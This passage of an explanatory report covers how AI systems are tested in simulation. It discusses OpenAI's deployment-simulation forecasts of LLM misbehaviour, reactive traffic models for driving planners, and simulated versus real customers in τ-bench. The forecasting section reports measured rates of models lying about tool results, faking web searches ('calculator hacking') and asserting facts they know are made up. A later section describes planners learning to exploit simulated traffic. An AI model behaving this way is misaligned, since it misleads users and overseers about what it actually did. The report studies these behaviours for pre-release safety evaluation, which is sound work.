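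A similar limit for the behaviour of other drivers would also have to account for timing. In the worked case, the test car stays on the recorded path, yet the replayed car's behaviour starts to look absurd when the test car is only 4 metres behind its recorded position. Statistical methods that reweight recorded interactions can correct for some departures, but only if the recorded agents sometimes did what the new agent would do.

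Replay can also be a starting point for reactive traffic. In *AETHER*, two recorded cars ignore each other while both are within a metre of their recorded positions, and the braking formula applies between them only after something has disturbed them. The recording already shows how the two drivers dealt with each other, and applying the formula earlier would make the cars keep larger gaps than they really kept.

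### Replaying a conversation up to the next reply

In a conversation, the agent's departure from the recording is nearly always immediate, since a new agent rarely writes the same words as the old one. OpenAI's answer is to end the replay just before the new agent speaks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they call deployment simulation:

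1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users. For each message, keep the conversation up to and including it, and delete everything later.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
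4. Fix the instructions for a grader, itself a language model, and use it to measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

This is an open-loop test, because the new reply never changes what happens next. Unlike the open-loop driving tests described earlier, it doesn't penalise the agent for differing from the recording, since the grader judges the new reply on its own merits.

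The method needs no simulated user, because the real user's messages are already recorded. The recorded part of the conversation is a real sample of what the old model and its users produced together, and the test samples one action from the new model. The forecast will be right if users bring the new model to similar points in similar conversations and the test reproduces the conditions of real use.

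### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest involved misleading the user, for example about what a tool had returned.

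OpenAI piloted the method before it released GPT-5.4, using recent conversations with GPT-5.2. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a new set on 20 April, the day before they looked at the real rates. The paper evaluates the second set, which the researchers made without knowing the real rates but after the model was in use.

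Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15. Because the rates range from around one to several hundred replies in 100,000, a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by separating common problems from rare ones.

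Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual evaluation, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They looked at categories of harmful content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual prompts did so in 7. Three of the usual prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt, so the results showed no direction of change. When the researchers included smaller changes, the gap narrowed to 20 of 27 correct for deployment simulation and 16 of 27 for the usual prompts.

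The simulation did not pass its most demanding comparison, which was with a naive baseline that assumes each kind of misbehaviour will be as common with the new model as with the last one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had lower error than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. The researchers emphasise the first group because large changes matter most for a decision about release. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, and selecting those that did puts a baseline of "no change" at a disadvantage.

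Some individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts the model knows it made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
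| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's deployment simulation accurately forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools, which the naive baseline would have missed completely. The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

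Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the third step, the search for unknown problems, can work. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' search later found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment. But this is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it doesn't show how many rarer ones the search would miss.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the test conditions were unrealistic or because people had different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. Let r(5.4) be the rate of some misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 is in real use, and let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when it writes the next reply in conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. The error in the forecast is then a product of two ratios:

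r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The first ratio on the right, which the researchers call environment fidelity, compares real use with a simulation of the same model on its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations match, any difference apart from sampling noise must come from the test conditions, such as the software that runs the model or the tools it can call. The second ratio, which they call prefix fidelity, compares simulations that differ only in the source of the conversations. The two errors can partly cancel, for example if the environment makes a forecast too low and the older conversations make it too high.

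Most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came from the test environment. With perfect test conditions, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the environment's errors were mainly caused by generating replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected.

For this kind of test, changes in what people typed mattered less than the engineering. That is encouraging for a method based on old conversations, but the experiment gave people little opportunity to change, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products and the comparison covers only the second and third weeks after release. The researchers warn against assuming that the forecasts would hold after a large change in what the model can do.

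The log-replay problem also applies to tools. A recorded tool result is exact if the new model issues the same command as the old one, but may be useless if it issues a different one. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services.

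A judge model then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them. Guessing would give 50%. But the judge and the imitation tools both ran on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed mistakes that a different model would have caught.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less,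 where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Surprisingly, such old conversations can still help forecast a model's faults. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates across five OpenAI models, even though about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. This suggests that many faults in a single reply depend more on the model than on exactly who is writing to it.

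The public conversations worked much less well for faults involving tools and longer tasks. Errors in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to such work were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A model's private reasoning helps a grader recognise deception, but an outside auditor usually can't read it. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misleading behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

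### What one reply leaves out

Deployment simulation has the new model continue conversations that the old model helped to create. If the old model was good at keeping conversations on track, the new model benefits from that at every step of the test, but not after release.

Suppose a shop's old refund agent always asks which card the customer paid with, and the new agent doesn't. In the recorded conversations, the customer has already named the card by the time the refund is due, so the new agent refunds the right one. With real customers, nobody will have mentioned a card, and the new agent may pick the wrong one. The test could catch the missing question only if the grader knew that the agent should have asked it at that point.

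The test also ends before the user can respond. The harm from a wrong answer may depend on whether the user spots the mistake or acts on it. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may give in when the user repeats it. In some recorded conversations the user does insist, but they are arguing with the old model's refusal, which may have been firmer or easier to get around than the new model's.

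Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI estimates that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations would lower that limit but would not reveal a failure that depends on a feature the old model didn't have.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. But their graders looked for faults only in the final reply, so this result is weak evidence about a refund request, where success depends on the whole exchange and the customer must be able to answer the agent's questions.

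## How are reactive road users built, and do they change the verdict?

A reactive simulated road user chooses its next movement based on what is happening around it. To make it do this, developers can write a formula, train a model on recorded traffic, or have simulated drivers practise among copies of themselves. Which method they use can affect which planner looks best. Two research teams replaced the same formula-driven traffic with learned traffic and reached opposite conclusions about some of the same planners.

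### A formula for following the car ahead

The Intelligent Driver Model comes from Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, who wanted to explain traffic jams on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration at each moment:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

- v is the car's speed and v₀ is the speed its driver would like to reach.
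- s is the gap to the car ahead, from bumper to bumper, and Δv is how fast that gap is closing.
- s* is the gap the driver wants. It depends on s₀, the gap drivers leave in standing traffic, and T, the time gap they like to keep while moving.
- a is the car's maximum acceleration and b is a comfortable rate of braking.
- δ controls how acceleration tails off as the car nears v₀. Treiber and colleagues set it to 4.

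The middle term stops the car from exceeding its desired speed, and the last term makes it brake when the gap is too small. The formula does not include cars in other lanes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulated driver is travelling at 10 metres per second and has a desired speed of 15. The nearest car in its lane is 50 metres ahead, moving at the same speed. If a is 1 m/s², b is 2 m/s², T is 1.5 seconds and s₀ is 2 metres, the simulated driver accelerates at 0.7 m/s². Now the test car, in the next lane and 10 metres ahead, slows to 8 metres per second, indicates and starts to edge across. The simulated driver keeps accelerating until the simulator counts the test car as being in its lane. Then s drops from 50 to 10 metres and the simulated driver brakes at 5 m/s², two and a half times the comfortable rate. A real driver would probably have eased off earlier, or sped up to close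 the gap.

Treiber and colleagues deliberately restricted their model to traffic in a single lane. They also made simulated drivers brake harder than necessary in an emergency, so that cars never crash into the car ahead. That is harmless in a study of traffic jams, but in a test it could reward a planner for cutting in and relying on the car behind to brake. Montali and colleagues call such drivers overly accommodating, while replayed drivers seem too aggressive because nothing makes them give way.

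### Learning to drive from recordings

SMART, the traffic model that won Waymo's 2024 competition, works much like a language model. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SMART*, built it in these steps:

1. Cut the recorded paths of road users into half-second pieces and keep a representative selection. Each piece, called a token, is a short movement such as rolling forward four metres while turning slightly left.
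2. Rewrite every recorded path as a sequence of tokens, choosing at each step the one that ends closest to the true position.
3. Cut the map into stretches of road no more than 5 metres long and turn these into tokens too.
4. Train a neural network to predict each road user's next token from its own earlier tokens, the nearby road, and the movements of other road users within 50 metres. The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
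5. During training, sometimes replace the closest token with one that is only nearly as close, and continue from the slightly wrong position. This teaches the network to recover from small errors, which could otherwise build up until cars collided or left the road.

The fourth step lets a SMART driver respond to a merging car. If drivers in the recordings tend to slow down when someone edges into their lane, the network can learn to give slower movements a higher probability in that situation.

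*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) added SMART to the simulator that comes with nuPlan, the set of driving recordings that ReactSim-Bench also uses. Every half second, this version of SMART takes in the last second of the scene, including what the agent under test has actually done, and outputs one token for each surrounding vehicle, specifying the movement it makes next.

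Hagedorn and colleagues always used the most probable token, so a test would give the same result every time. This makes failures easier to investigate but also removes the less common behaviour the network learned. If 80% of real drivers yield at a merge, and SMART has learned this perfectly, every simulated driver in that situation may still yield. The assertive agent in the earlier example would then score 1.00 instead of 0.80.

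### Practising among copies

Self-play trains simulated road users without having them imitate anyone. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) put up to 64 copies of one small neural network into each of thousands of scenes from Waymo's recordings. Each copy earned a reward for reaching the place where the recorded driver ended up, and lost points for colliding or leaving the road. After a day of training on a single processor, the copies reached their goals 99.8% of the time in 10,000 new scenes, and the combined rate of collisions and leaving the road was below 0.8%. This reward doesn't encourage the copies to drive like people, so *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) also penalised drivers when the probabilities they gave to different movements departed from those of a model trained on human driving. The realism score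 rose from 0.710 to 0.741 on Waymo's scale, largely because of this penalty. The resulting model also ran about ten times as fast as SMART.

### How Waymo scores realism

Entrants in Waymo's competition receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers then compare these with what really happened:

1. For each road user, they measure features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and distance to the road edge in all 32 futures.
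2. They build a histogram of each feature, pooling the values from every moment.
3. They look up how much of the histogram lies at the recorded values. This is the likelihood of the recording under the simulation.
4. They take a weighted average of the likelihoods for all the features, then average across scenes.

Suppose a recorded car waited at a junction for the full eight seconds. If the simulated car waits in 24 of the 32 futures, about 75% of its speed histogram is at zero, so the likelihood of the recorded speed is about 0.75. If it drives off in all 32, the likelihood is close to zero.

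A recording shows only one of the things a driver might have done, and the method handles this sensibly. In tests by Montali and colleagues, a model that produced 32 different futures scored 11% higher than the same model repeating its best guess 32 times. But because the last step averages likelihoods across scenes, the most faithful model does not always get the best score. For example, if a feature depends only on whether a driver yields at a merge, and 80% of drivers do, a model that yields 80% of the time would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while one that always yields would average 0.80.

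The score can also reward copying mistakes in the data. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of a sample of Waymo's recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, almost certainly because of labelling errors. Collisions and leaving the road make up half the score. When she removed these events from an otherwise exact copy of the recordings, the copy scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the competition's leaderboard.

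On this scale, SMART scores 0.76 and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) scores 0.62, according to figures collected by Hagedorn and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from how well cars keep to the road, where SMART scores 0.86 and IDM scores 0.56. The scores are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.72, for interactions between road users, which matter most when testing a planner.

### Controlling the test car as well

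Entrants also simulate the test car, as noted earlier, and this is the most serious objection to using the competition as a guide to reactive traffic. Montali and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing entries with planners that the entrants do not control.

The arrangement can even favor models that react less. In Montali and colleagues' results, one model's score fell from 0.575 to 0.338 when it updated its plan ten times a second instead of twice. Zhang and colleagues explain that frequent updates let small errors build up, and that they bring little benefit in the competition because no outside planner does anything unexpected. In ReactSim-Bench, where the test car follows a path that the traffic model did not generate, updating more often generally helped.

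Zhang and colleagues also found that more realistic models did not always react better. Besides the earlier comparison of MTR and CTG, they cite CATK, a version of SMART with extra training. CATK was slightly more realistic than SMART but caused slightly more collisions with the test car (0.1426 per scene, compared with 0.1419). The difference is about two collisions in 2,636 scenes, so it is weak evidence that CATK reacts worse. Of the six models, the three closest to the recordings had the fewest collisions, so realism seems to help. But MTR did nearly as well as those three despite being the furthest from the recordings.

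The overall collision rates may matter more to someone testing a planner. Even with the best models, simulated cars drove into the test car in about one of every seven scenes, although reasonable drivers could have avoided these collisions. Ordinary tests are less demanding than ReactSim-Bench, so the rate should be lower there, but switching from replay to learned traffic will not eliminate every false crash.

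### The same planners in three kinds of traffic

To test whether the traffic model changes the results, Hagedorn and colleagues ran 13 planners through 1,090 scenes of 15 seconds each, first with rule-based traffic and then with SMART. They took the log-replay scores from earlier papers. A planner earns up to 100 points in each scene for progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance, but gets zero if it causes a collision or leaves the road.

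| Planner | How it works | Replay | Rule-based traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Hand-written rules | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 53 | 51 | 43 |
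| Recorded human | Replay of the original drive | 94 | 80 | 76 |

Every planner except the Intelligent Driver Model scored lower in SMART traffic than in rule-based traffic. Planners that imitate people lost 5.2 points on average, and those that follow hand-written rules lost 2.0. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that testing in rule-based traffic overstates planners' performance and distorts their ranking.

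The scores support the first part of this better than the second, and even the first part assumes that SMART traffic is closer to real traffic. The 13 planners form 78 pairs. By their rounded scores, only one pair swapped places between rule-based and SMART traffic, though several ties appeared or disappeared. In these scenes, a developer who only wanted to choose the better of two planners would nearly always have made the same choice with either kind of traffic.

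Some planners did better with SMART in certain situations. When the Intelligent Driver Model was both the planner and the traffic, neither accounted for cars in the next lane, which led to collisions and sudden braking. With SMART as the traffic, the planner's score rose by 9 points in scenes with lane changes. Traffic that reacts to the wrong things can therefore make a planner look worse than it is.

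### Why the recorded human scores 76

The recorded human driver scored 94 under replay, 80 in rule-based traffic and 76 in SMART traffic. The last two scores are lower because the human's car repeats its recorded movements whatever the simulated cars do, so they don't show that people drive worse than PDM-Closed. If a simulated car ahead pulls away from a light more slowly than the real one did, the replayed car drives into the back of it and scores zero for the scene.

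Here the traffic can react but the recorded human driver cannot, which is the reverse of the problem with log replay. The human's score is therefore not a benchmark for good driving in reactive traffic, but it roughly indicates how much the simulated traffic differs from the recording in ways that affect the test car. By this measure, SMART's traffic differs slightly more than the formula's, even though its cars end up much closer to their recorded positions on average.

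### A second learned traffic model gives the opposite result

Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison for nuPlan-R, but replaced the rule-based cars with a diffusion model. Both teams used Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenes. Their results with rule-based traffic differ by less than 1.5 points for the planners below, which suggests that their set-ups were otherwise much the same.

| Planner on Test14-hard | Rule-based traffic, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART traffic | Rule-based traffic, Peng and colleagues | Diffusion traffic |
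|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Recorded human | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by about 8 in diffusion traffic. Each team presents its own traffic as more realistic than the formula's and has measurements to support this. For example, Peng and colleagues show that the time their cars would take to collide at their current speeds has a distribution much closer to that of real traffic.

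PlanTF, which does not use diffusion, gained more than Diffusion Planner, so Diffusion Planner's gain may not come from meeting traffic built with the same technique.

The recorded human's score suggests another explanation, that the diffusion traffic stays close to the recordings. The score rises to 86 in diffusion traffic, and on an easier set of scenes it rises from 76 to 94, the score Hagedorn and colleagues report for plain replay. On those easier scenes, PlanTF scores 85 and Diffusion Planner 88 in diffusion traffic, close to their replay scores of 85 and 90 in the first table. The scenes are not identical, so the comparison is only suggestive. The traffic could stay close to the recordings partly because Peng and colleagues simulate only the cars likely to interact most with the test car and replay the rest. Planners that imitate people would then benefit because gaps would open where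 a human driver would have expected them. The results may therefore show that these planners handle interactions well, as Peng and colleagues conclude, or that the traffic suits any planner that drives like the person in the recording.

Some pairs of planners rank in the same order in every test. Diffusion Planner, for instance, beats PlanTF with every kind of traffic in both tables, so a developer can be more confident about that order than about the order of Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed.

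### Planners that learn from the traffic they are tested in

Developers increasingly train planners in simulation too, and a planner may learn to exploit the simulated drivers it trains with. The planner CaRL learned by trial and error among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. These cars brake for anything that gets in front of them, so a planner could earn rewards by cutting in, and testing it in the same traffic would make this habit look like good driving.

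Hagedorn and colleagues found a possible case of this. They tested the planners on lane changes in scenes from interPlan, another benchmark, which adds extra cars to real recordings. In the densest traffic, CaRL scored 66 among rule-based cars and 29 among SMART cars. In one dense scene they illustrate, CaRL changed lanes suddenly inside a junction, and a SMART car collided with it.

The researchers take the drop as a sign that CaRL depends on the traffic it trained with, but the evidence is thin. There were only ten dense scenes, so four extra collisions could account for the whole drop. Planners that learned by imitating recordings also fell sharply, with PlanTF going from 74 to 42 and GC-PGP from 61 to 0. They say lane changes are often impossible in such dense traffic, which would hurt any planner that attempted one. CaRL also did better with SMART than with rule-based traffic when there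 were fewer cars, and it came first with SMART on both of the larger sets of scenes.

A better test would be to train one copy of CaRL with rule-based traffic and another with SMART, then test each in both kinds of traffic. If each did best in the traffic it had trained with, that would be much stronger evidence of overfitting. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest training CaRL with SMART as a next step. Until someone does this, developers can at least test a planner in traffic it did not train with.

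### No results from the road

Hagedorn and colleagues say that SMART traffic narrows the sim-to-real gap. Their evidence is that SMART's cars resemble recorded traffic more closely than rule-based cars do. But neither they nor Peng and colleagues drove any of the planners on a road, so nobody can tell whether PDM-Closed's score became more accurate or less accurate when it fell from 93 to 89.

Chang and colleagues tested 38 planners among their self-play drivers and also had no results from real roads. They treated a weaker correlation between scores in this traffic and scores under log replay as a sign of more realistic testing, especially of collisions. Good reactive traffic should weaken the correlation, because replay creates false crashes, but traffic that behaved at random would weaken it too.

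Real driving could settle some of these questions without a trial of every planner. The most useful difference between results from SMART and the diffusion model is for PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner in difficult scenes, so a developer could run those two planners in similar situations with human drivers on a test track. The result would be evidence for one traffic model over the other, at least for those situations and for drivers who know they are in a test.

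## How well do simulated users predict what happens with real people?

Simulated users are easier to check against reality than simulated traffic, because real people can take their place in a chat without endangering anyone. In 2026, two research teams repeated a widely used simulated test with several hundred people playing the customer. With most simulated customers, the agent's overall success rate was within about 15 percentage points of its rate with people. The simulated customers were less reliable at predicting which tasks the agent would fail, which customers it would fail and who would be to blame.

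### Putting people in the simulated customer's place

Both teams used τ-bench, the customer-service test introduced earlier, in which a language model plays the customer and a program checks the final database and the agent's messages. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?* quotes an airline task in which the customer wants the agent to move a flight to the next day or, if that isn't possible, to cancel it and book another. To test the simulated customer, researchers can give the same instructions to a person and leave everything else unchanged.

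### Customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. To choose the tasks, the researchers first ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They then picked three tasks for each number of successes, from zero to five.

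This choice of tasks fixes the average simulated success rate at 50%. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the two averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs. The researchers measure these errors with a calibration error, the average absolute gap between simulated and human success rates across levels of difficulty, which was 15.1 percentage points for US participants.

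The way the researchers chose the tasks probably exaggerates the gap on the hardest ones, which the agent failed in all five simulated runs. An agent that completes a task a fifth of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so new simulated runs would probably have produced some successes. Task selection doesn't explain the gap on the tasks completed three times out of five. The agent averaged 67.8% across all the retail tasks, so new simulated runs on the three tasks in this group would, if anything, tend to score higher and widen the gap. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

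The size of the error also depended on who played the customer. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 of the AAVE speakers were in that age group. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would not see that the agent served one group of Americans worse than another.

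The agent's success rate also depends on which language model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with four models as the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the customer model between two releases could easily mistake a change of this size for an improvement in the agent.

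The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. The agent caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, while the customer's share rose from 40.0% to 62.2%. Developers who study simulated failures may therefore spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it cope with confused customers. However, some participants may have failed because they misread their instructions, and real customers don't need instructions to know what they want to return.

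### Scoring 31 simulators against 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 451 people in the United States played the customer in all 165 tasks. Three different people did each task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers and scored each model on the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. The index is the average of six parts:

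- Communication style, such as how long and how polite the customer's messages are.
- Information pattern, such as how much the customer reveals in the first two messages.
- Clarification, such as how often the customer asks questions or sounds unsure.
- Reaction to errors, such as how often the customer complains or tries another approach.
- Task outcomes, which is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points.
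- Ratings, which measures how closely the model's survey answers about a conversation match those of the person who took part in it.

The first four parts compare averages for simulated and human customers. If a feature has the value M for the model and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o therefore scores 2 × 1.0 / 30.0 × 100 = 6.7 for this feature. The score for communication style is the average of the scores for eight such features.

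DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall score, 76.0, the average of its six scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3). To find out what a realistic simulated customer would score, the researchers compared the three groups of people with each other and got 92.7.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Task outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
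| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

The ranking of simulators depends somewhat on the agent. In a smaller comparison of five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o ranked in the top two.

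A developer who wants to predict an agent's success rate should use the column for task outcomes rather than the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of the 31 models on the index but had the lowest calibration error, 8.1 points, which is as low as the error between one group of people and another. GPT-5.1 ranked fourth on the index with an error of 17.2 points. Task outcomes make up only a sixth of the index, and their scores vary less than those for style, so a simulator with a humanlike style can rank highly even if it predicts task outcomes poorly.

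The first four parts also compare groups rather than individuals. Suppose that 15% of real customers are polite in every message and the rest never are. A simulator in which every customer is polite in 15% of messages would get a perfect score for politeness, although it contains neither kind of customer.

### Why simulated customers can make the test easier

Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that simulated customers are too cooperative and so give agents an "easy mode". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained a polite word such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15.3% of people's messages. People were also more likely to call the agent useless, while GPT-4o was more likely to suggest another way forward.

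In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing this customer gave a name and postcode, then a user name after the agent failed to match those to an account. When the agent later asked which order the purifier was in, the person wasn't sure. The person sent eight messages in all. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the agent's first request in full sentences, giving the name and postcode and saying it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the payment method together, and sent three messages in all.

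This explanation fits the overall results, because agents succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as users than with people. But the researchers did not isolate the effect of cooperation, and other evidence is mixed. In *UserProxyBench*, agents did slightly worse when the simulated user gave away information too early, whereas they should have done better if the explanation were right.

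Attempts to make simulated customers less cooperative have also had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the calibration error for the groups with the largest errors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini broader instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and get frustrated when the agent made mistakes. In 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Telling a customer model to act more like a person may make it exaggerate some human behaviors.

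The human success rate of 63.6% may be too high. The researchers used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had not played their part properly. When they checked it on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it was more likely to reject conversations with curt or confused participants, those who remained were easier to serve than the public. The true gap could then be larger than the 14 points measured with the most lenient simulated customer.

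### When the customer and the database disagree

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. They also considered 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The database check may still be right. A customer can't see the shop's records, so she may leave happy when the agent has sent her refund to the wrong card. She may also be dissatisfied with an agent that correctly refused a refund that the shop's policy didn't allow. However, earlier audits found errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and answer keys, so some agents may have failed the check for doing the right thing. A shop would want to know both results, because it loses money if the records are wrong and loses customers if they leave annoyed.

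Simulated customers can't easily replace real ones in rating the agent either. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations more favourably than the people who had taken part. Asked whether the agent seemed human, it answered 1.11 steps higher than they did on average, on a scale of no, partially and yes. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who relied on its ratings would overestimate how pleasant the agent is to deal with and slightly underestimate how often customers think it succeeds.

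### Models trained to act as users

Companies train chatbots to be helpful, clear and patient, which may be why they make unrealistic customers. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model to write the user's side of the conversation instead:

1. They took 384,336 conversations between ChatGPT and the public from WildChat, the collection that OpenAI's researchers used for their replay experiments.
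2. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details.
3. They trained a model to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far.
4. They added a special marker for the end of the conversation, so that the model would also learn when to leave.

The resulting model, UserLM-8B, was more like a real user than GPT-4o in several ways. An AI-text detector gave its opening messages an average probability of 80% of being written by a human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. It was also better at staying in its role. When the assistant said it didn't know the answer to a quiz question and asked the user for it, UserLM-8B avoided giving an answer 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

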